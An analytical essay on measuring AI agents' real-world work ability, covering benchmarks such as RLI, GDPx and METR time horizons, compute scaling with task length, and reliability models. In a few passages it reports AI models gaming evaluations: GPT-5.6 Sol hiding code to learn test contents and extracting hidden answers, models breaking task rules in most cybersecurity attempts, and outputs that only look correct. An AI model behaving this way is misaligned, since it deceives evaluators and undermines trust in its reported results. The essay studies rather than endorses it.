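The best system scored 2.5% at launch. The newest scores, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. On the S-shaped curve that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, going from 2.5% to 15.8% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 88%.

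But the test conditions changed along with the models. The evaluators raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. They gave the newer models up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Nobody has separated the effect of these changes from the effect of better models.

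If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Fable 5 often spent less, so $950 is an upper limit, but that figure leaves out the cost of finding the roughly one project in six that passed.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators, and the attempt gives unusually direct evidence on automatic scoring. It built an AI judge that opened the files, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept them. It tuned the judge on four earlier systems, until the judge passed about 3% of their projects, close to the 3.3% that people had passed. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

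| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The pass rate had roughly doubled by human judgment but risen about sixfold by the AI judge's. One reason is that newer models produce work that looks right at a glance. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Two new models are a small sample, but the judge exaggerated progress most for the latest systems, as one would fear from automatic scoring.

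RLI also gives a reason to doubt that, outside software, human working time measures difficulty for AI. Models' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

### GDPx

In November 2026, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released *GDPx*, a harder test of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist companies supplied the 206 tasks.

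The tasks take place in simulated workplaces, and a model has eight hours for each. In one finance task, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts among some 2,000 files. Tasks in some fields are graded pass or fail, and tasks in others can earn partial credit. The overall score weights the eleven fields equally and averages three attempts, according to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*.

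When GDPx launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Their average costs per task were $51.41, $16.29 and $53.99, according to the Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir). Dividing cost by score gives about $430, $150 and $560 per completed task, but these figures are approximate because the benchmark gives partial credit. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%.

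GDPx involves both kinds of selection. Its makers wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, and they present the low scores as an advantage because models will take longer to reach the top score. But Tamindir points out that the companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers. Developers can presumably buy training data for the same kinds of work, so GDPx scores may rise faster than AI's ability at work for which nobody sells training data.

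### Hard tasks, missing context or safety filters?

A low score on a realistic test is only weak evidence that the work needs more compute, because several other things can cause it.

Safety filters, which developers add to block requests that look dangerous, can lower a model's score because GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues say this happens to some models in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the field that studies whether AI behaves as people intend. At launch, GPT-6 Astra ranked third overall but first when those three fields were excluded. But filters can't explain the lowest scores, which were in law and finance. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5's overall score of 12% therefore came from an average of about 15% in the other nine fields, most of which have no such filters.

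The alignment scores may also be low because models break rules, which may have little to do with ability. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts.

Missing context probably matters more. GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, consists of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote from their own work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, who introduced it, found that the best models were approaching the experts' quality. GDPval's prompts contain all the information the model needs, but in GDPx the model has to search for it. The model also has to search in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that spreads each project over thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge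 work*, Fable 5 led that test but fully solved only 3% of the 91 tasks, at over $31 per task. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that they could have found only by combining several sources.

Marking rules also account for some of the difference. The data company Surge AI gave models 100 real professional documents, such as dosage tables and contracts, with questions about them. GPT-5.5 met 76.8% of the marking criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 25% of the tasks. The same performance could therefore be called fairly good or poor, depending on which number was reported.

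| Test | Where the model gets its information | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | The client's brief and files | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace, which it must search | Tasks passed, with partial credit in some fields | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of scattered files | Tasks that meet every criterion | 3% (Fable 5) |
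| Surge AI's document test | A document supplied with the question | Tasks that meet every criterion | 25% (GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Tools and context it must gather | Share of criteria met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |

Some of the work does seem inherently hard for AI. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. They gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch AI's house style and asked for a graphic. The model's chart was cluttered with too much information, while the human designer's was simple. The model had the context, and no filter blocked it. An average of 65% still meant that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models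 on such tasks, including those two, and none met the standard for employees.

That pattern fits tractability selection, since the clearly defined tasks are also the easiest for developers to train on. It doesn't show how much compute the other tasks would take. A model that fails because it overlooked a file might need more inference compute to read everything, or a harness that keeps better notes, and neither requires a larger training run.

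Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed RLI, GDPval and *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional-services work. They expect scores on all three to rise as AI becomes more useful, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. RLI, for example, leaves out any project that requires talking to the client.

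### What the Epoch Capabilities Index inherits

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it also reflects the choices of the people who made them. No model has scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, by finding the S-shaped curves that best fit the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable numbers, because other models have scores on both of their benchmarks.

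A model's rank on an overall index depends on which tests the index includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports Epoch AI's scores for its overall index and for versions restricted to one subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. With more software tests and fewer mathematics tests in the index, Fable 5.1 might have ranked higher overall.

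Adding a test of real work would have a limited effect on the fit at first. The S-shaped curve flattens near zero as well as near the top, so a small improvement in capability raises a model's score only about a fifth as much at 5% as at 50%. The best systems score between 3% and 20% on several of the realistic tests, so progress there barely changes their scores, and random variation can easily hide it. Tests on which models score near 50% give a clearer signal and influence the fit more.

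A capability that no benchmark tests has no effect on the ECI. The index could rise at a constant rate for years whether or not AI was getting better at projects with loose requirements, because almost no scores exist for such projects. A steady rise in the ECI supports the steady-gains view only for the kinds of task that its benchmarks contain. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores, but both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

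## Do longer tasks cost disproportionately more compute?

Long unsupervised work is the easiest of the four missing capabilities to chart, because METR has measured it since 2025 in a single unit, the time a skilled person needs. The low-hanging-fruit view would gain support if a task twice as long took far more than twice the compute, such as four or ten times as much, especially if that multiple kept rising as tasks got longer.

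### Why length should cost more

Suppose a developer can use a billion tokens to train a model with reinforcement learning. By AISI's rule of thumb, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, so a billion tokens allow up to a million attempts at the short task or a thousand at the long one. If the reward records only success or failure, each attempt yields at most one bit of information, so the long task provides about a thousandth as much feedback for the same compute. That feedback is also less useful, because a failure after hours of work could come from any of thousands of steps.

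A long attempt can also use more compute per step, because at each step an agent reads what it has done so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length quadruples the reading. Developers reuse much of the calculation for text the model has already read, which reduces the compute needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

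In 2020, Ajeya Cotra turned the argument about practice into a multiplication. Her report on "biological anchors" used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the economy. In simplified form:

training compute = FLOP per second to run the model × seconds per training example × number of examples

Horizon length is Cotra's term for the time that one example takes. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Erdil's figure for the brain, and needs ten billion examples (an invented number). If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. If each lasts a 40-hour working week, training takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 144,000 times as much. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take more than seven years to cover that gap.

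Cotra ran her calculation with short, medium and long horizons because nobody knew whether a model has to train on examples as long as the tasks it will do. A model that could learn to do a week's work from one-second examples, such as predicting the next word, would need only the smaller, short-horizon amount of compute.

Even the long version of the formula doesn't predict a slowdown if compute keeps multiplying at the same rate. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Ord estimated, and developers put all the growth into longer examples. Task length then doubles about every 3.3 months. If doubling the length took four times the compute instead of twice, task length would still double steadily, about every 6.7 months. The doubling would slow over time only if longer tasks needed a larger multiple of compute for each doubling, or if compute grew more slowly.

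### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, describes the method. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it sets the length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on tokens and time.

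METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

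On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for someone who knows the project well.

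METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend from 2023 to November 2026

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, before METR fixed a bug in March, so the latest of them may be slightly high.

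| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

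In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 that were mostly confusing, faulty or easy to cheat on, and revising 53. Its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and that since 2024 from 109 days to 89, though the two sets of models largely overlapped. The choice of tasks can therefore change the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

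The scale is least reliable for long tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. If the estimates were twice the true times, the strongest models would appear one doubling better than they are. Fitting the curve also requires tasks that a model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks in Cotra's count of those longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

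In June, cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on what it did with such attempts:

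| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range of the tasks |

The lowest and highest values are at least 4.5 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at any pace METR has measured since 2023. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

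On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

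The series runs from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 hours for Astra, which is about 9.4 doublings in 42 months, or a rough average of one every 4.5 months. The latest pace, one doubling every 3.6 months, is faster than that average, so the chart shows no sign yet that longer tasks are slowing progress. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so it is impossible to tell whether the pace slowed a little or the measurement changed.

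Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then rises almost evenly with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

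Fithian's result partly supports the low-hanging-fruit view, since models passed through the easier range of task lengths first. But horizons kept doubling past 30 minutes, where each doubling was harder, so ability must have been growing faster than before. His fit also shows no sign that difficulty rises ever more steeply beyond 30 minutes, though for tasks of eight hours or more it relies mainly on estimated rather than measured human times.

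### Why longer tasks haven't slowed the trend

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI progress hadn't slowed if harder tasks take more compute to practise. Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three answers, one of which is that developers waste a great deal of compute and keep finding ways to waste less. He repeats a story that the first attempt to train GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a low-precision format, which can make the total very inaccurate. Fixing a mistake like that could more than make up for the extra compute that longer tasks need. But the story is second-hand, and he doubts that even people inside the laboratories know how much of their compute is wasted.

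He also suggests that people can't judge how fast AI is improving once it is about as clever as they are. That can't explain METR's chart, which is based on whether programs pass tests and how long people took, not on anyone's impression of a model's intelligence.

Goedecke also argues that long tasks need traits other than intelligence, such as memory, familiarity with tools and persistence. He cites an Apple study that gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with more and more disks. He thinks the models failed because they worked out that the solution needed hundreds of steps and stopped trying, though they could easily have written a program to carry out those steps. He suspects that models learned to persist by practicing on longer and longer tasks.

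If he is right, models may not need to relearn every skill at every task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. A developer could then teach those skills through pretraining and short tasks, and use a modest amount of practice on long tasks to teach persistence and recovery from mistakes. Cotra's multiplication would overstate the compute needed because most of the examples could stay short.

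The evidence for this kind of generalisation is indirect, since developers don't publish how long their training tasks are. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a discussion on LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.5 improved mainly on longer tasks, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, similar to earlier models'. Models can evidently improve on long tasks before they have perfected short ones. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on many long tasks.

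Breaking work into pieces is another way to avoid a disproportionate increase in compute. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and converted a large game to run on another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, says the agents did better than their measured horizons would suggest. These jobs have detailed specifications and plenty of tests, so an agent can finish one part, check it and move on. Anthropic's account of an operating system built by more than 1,000 copies of one model is a similar example. METR leaves out tasks that split into independent pieces, so breaking up work explains less of its chart than of these projects.

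Agents can reread less by keeping notes or condensing their histories. If an agent replaces its history with a summary of fixed length, the reading per step stops growing, and total reading rises only in proportion to the number of steps. GPT-6 Astra gained 45 points on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, which suggests that memory can matter as much as the model. The surrounding software mattered less on METR's tasks. When METR moved its old tasks to different testing software, Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, well within the uncertainty. But METR did not design the comparison to test memory, and most of its tasks at the time were shorter than a day.

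Reinforcement learning also used little compute at first, so developers could run longer attempts, and more of them at once, while adding little to total training compute. A 2025 comment on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that this explained the recent acceleration but would soon run out, because Grok 4 already used almost as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It predicted a one-off gain worth less than a year of the older trend.

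So far the gain has been larger. Had horizons kept doubling every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, they would have reached about five hours by September 2026. Astra's horizon of a working week is nearly eight times that, a level the old trend would have taken about 19 more months to reach. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than the comment assumed, or something else replaced it as the main source of gains. Outsiders can't tell which without training figures from developers.

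Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argues that steady trends in AI come from many hard-won advances, each of which seems at the time as if it should push progress above the trend. Without them, progress would have slowed. If so, longer tasks may well need disproportionately more compute despite the straight line, because new ideas have so far made up the difference. The trend then depends on developers continuing to find ideas at the same rate.

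### Does the horizon follow compute?

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how time horizons would respond to a slowdown in compute. They found that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year and that horizons had grown about as fast. This matches Cotra's formula with a fixed number of examples and a fixed model size, but it's weak evidence, since any two quantities that grow at steady rates will appear to move together.

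Horizons have since grown faster than physical compute. Doubling every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold a year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. Effective compute is the fairer comparison. If it grows twelvefold a year, each doubling of the horizon has recently taken about 2.1 times as much effective compute, down from about 3.8 times when horizons doubled every 196 days.

The result depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, doubling task length would take only 1.5 times the compute. If algorithms also improve fiftyfold a year, the highest estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues, it would take nearly five times. This range includes compute rising in proportion to task length and compute rising considerably faster. The algorithmic estimates also predate much of the growth in reinforcement learning.

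Anthropic's recent record is evidence that progress can speed up without compute growing faster. METR worked inside the company from August to October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but was very uncertain about that number.

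Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### What long runs cost

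The compute needed to do a long task is separate from the compute needed to learn to do it. The most direct evidence on the compute needed to do one is AISI's comparison of tokens with human time, which gave exponents between 0.7 and 1.0. A 40-hour task takes 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task at an exponent of 1, and about 13 times as many at 0.7. On tasks that models can solve, the tokens per hour of human work therefore stay level or fall as tasks get longer. But AISI counted the fewest tokens any model had needed, so the figures leave out tokens used in failed attempts.

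METR found the opposite when it gave agents more money to work on a hard problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction had taken them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

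Six AI models tried to speed up training, starting from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, gains that would have cost roughly $2,500 and $3,750 in human time. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents were good value for small improvements, but their returns diminished as spending rose, whereas METR assumed that human costs rise in proportion to the speedup. One contest can't establish a general rule, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

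The heaviest users spend far more on agents than these experiments did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, and its researchers seem to think the agents are worth it. The median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

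### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, but the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a single model may have a horizon of days for one kind of work and minutes for another.

Some of the difference between domains may come from token limits. AISI's higher limit lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon in computer security about sevenfold, so a domain can look far behind just because evaluators stopped the runs early.

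Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of the several measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the main targets of reinforcement learning. Progress did not clearly speed up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If longer tasks came to need less compute mainly where practice is easy to score, METR's 3.6-month figure should not carry over to office work or research.

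OpenAI's update covers work that the company's researchers gave to agents. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks gained slightly more on the scale that METR's curve uses, so length did not slow progress over those seven months.

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. A fit to two points is very crude, but it suggests that agents are improving somewhat more slowly at real research tasks than at METR's. They also start from a much lower level, since Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a week. Naam, who uses the stricter 80% standard, finds a wider gap that is still growing, with horizons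 of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of OpenAI's tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. These tasks may also have differed in length, but success rates in the two length bands were only 11 points apart in October. METR found the same unevenness in its November update. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, even though the time horizon for checkable software work had reached a week.

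## Is reliability harder to buy with compute than capability?

The time horizons METR usually quotes are the task lengths at which a model fails half the time. Few employers would hand over work to a model that fails that often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. If succeeding 99 times in 100 takes far more compute than succeeding half the time, those horizons could keep doubling while people still can't leave much work to AI unsupervised.

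### How small errors add up

Suppose a task consists of steps that must all go right, and an agent has the same chance of success at each one. Then:

success at the task = (success at one step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. It will finish a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

To finish the 100-step task half the time, the agent can make at most one error in about 145 steps. To finish it 99 times in 100, it can make at most one in about 10,000, so its error rate has to be nearly 70 times lower. Errors that the agent repairs don't count. Programmers usually notice a mistyped line when the program crashes, and so do many agents.

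### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Success then halves with each fixed stretch of time, as radioactive material does with each half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

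Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which would explain why an agent that can do one day's work often can't do two.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 0.015 times. Each further "nine", such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, and he calculated that at that rate the 80% horizon would reach a given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

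We can convert those delays into compute, using the recent rate of about 2.1 times as much effective compute for each doubling of the horizon. Raising success at a task from 50% to 80% would then take about 3.4 times the compute, and raising it from 50% to 99% about 90 times. Each further nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would take another twelvefold increase, or one more year at the recent pace. High reliability would therefore take much more compute, but progress towards it need not slow down, because the multiple stays the same for each nine.

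Ord found that his constant-hazard curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, though he hadn't run a formal comparison. It didn't fit human performance. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as about 6%, because it halves the rate with each doubling of task length instead of every 1.5 hours.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak workers.

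### What the measured horizons show

METR's estimates for several models put the 80% horizon well below Ord's prediction:

| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Newer | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Older | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
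| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Newer | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At most 0.25 |

The Opus 4.6 figures predate METR's March 2026 bug fix, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam. Pairs from the two task sets aren't strictly comparable, since METR (2026) found that Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 11% longer on the newer set.

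In 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons were growing at about the same rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, gives doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Since then, the comparison has depended on which model is used as the endpoint. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about 8 times and the 80% horizon only 6.7 times. But by Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon had doubled at least 8.1 times and the 80% horizon 8.6 times. Reliability seemed to fall behind with the Opus models and then catch up, which may be noise.

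Real work gives more reason for concern. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for research inside OpenAI, about an eighth of the roughly two-hour 50% horizon that OpenAI's figures imply. His estimate already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and broken tools. He also found that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI.

### What nobody has measured at 99%

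The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. He notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, including very short ones on which it is hard to time people accurately. It expects the 99% trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

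METR's expectation is reasonable for the pace, but we also need to know the starting point, which depends on the shape of the curve between 80% and 99%. Hamilton (2026) thought it implausible that two-day tasks were just longer versions of two-hour ones, and refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on.

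Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate because every model had a k below 1, meaning that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts k at about 0.6 for agents, with little change as models improved, and 0.37 for people. An agent with a low k does better on very long tasks than a constant hazard predicts but worse on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach.

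For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while the Weibull with a k of 0.6 gives about two minutes. If each doubling of the horizon still took 2.1 times the effective compute, raising success at a task from 50% to 99% would take about 90 times the compute under the constant hazard and about 1,900 times under the Weibull. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

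A low k doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more dependable during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Agents then get through the first hour of 60% of tasks and the first two hours of 45%. They fail 40% of tasks in the first hour, but only 25% of the remaining tasks in the second. The failure rate falls only because agents have already failed most of the hard tasks.

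Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't be used to distinguish this from a real improvement, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly falls during a task, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data, it seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

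### When repetition buys reliability

A developer can also buy reliability with inference compute, by running the same model several times. How much this helps depends on whether the attempts fail independently and whether anyone can recognise a correct one. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and makes three attempts at each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% |
| Majority vote, with independent errors | 89.6% |
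| A perfect checker picks out a correct attempt, with independent errors | 99.2% |
| Either method, if the agent always fails the same 20% of tasks | 80% |

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, a majority vote over three attempts is right 89.6% of the time: all three succeed 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two succeed 38.4% of the time. A perfect checker needs only one success, so it fails only when all three attempts do, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Reaching 99% by voting takes 13 attempts, and so 13 times the inference compute for every use. Voting also works only when answers can be compared, as sums can, whereas two correct programs may not share a line. If the agent succeeds less than half the time, majority voting makes it less reliable, while a perfect checker still helps.

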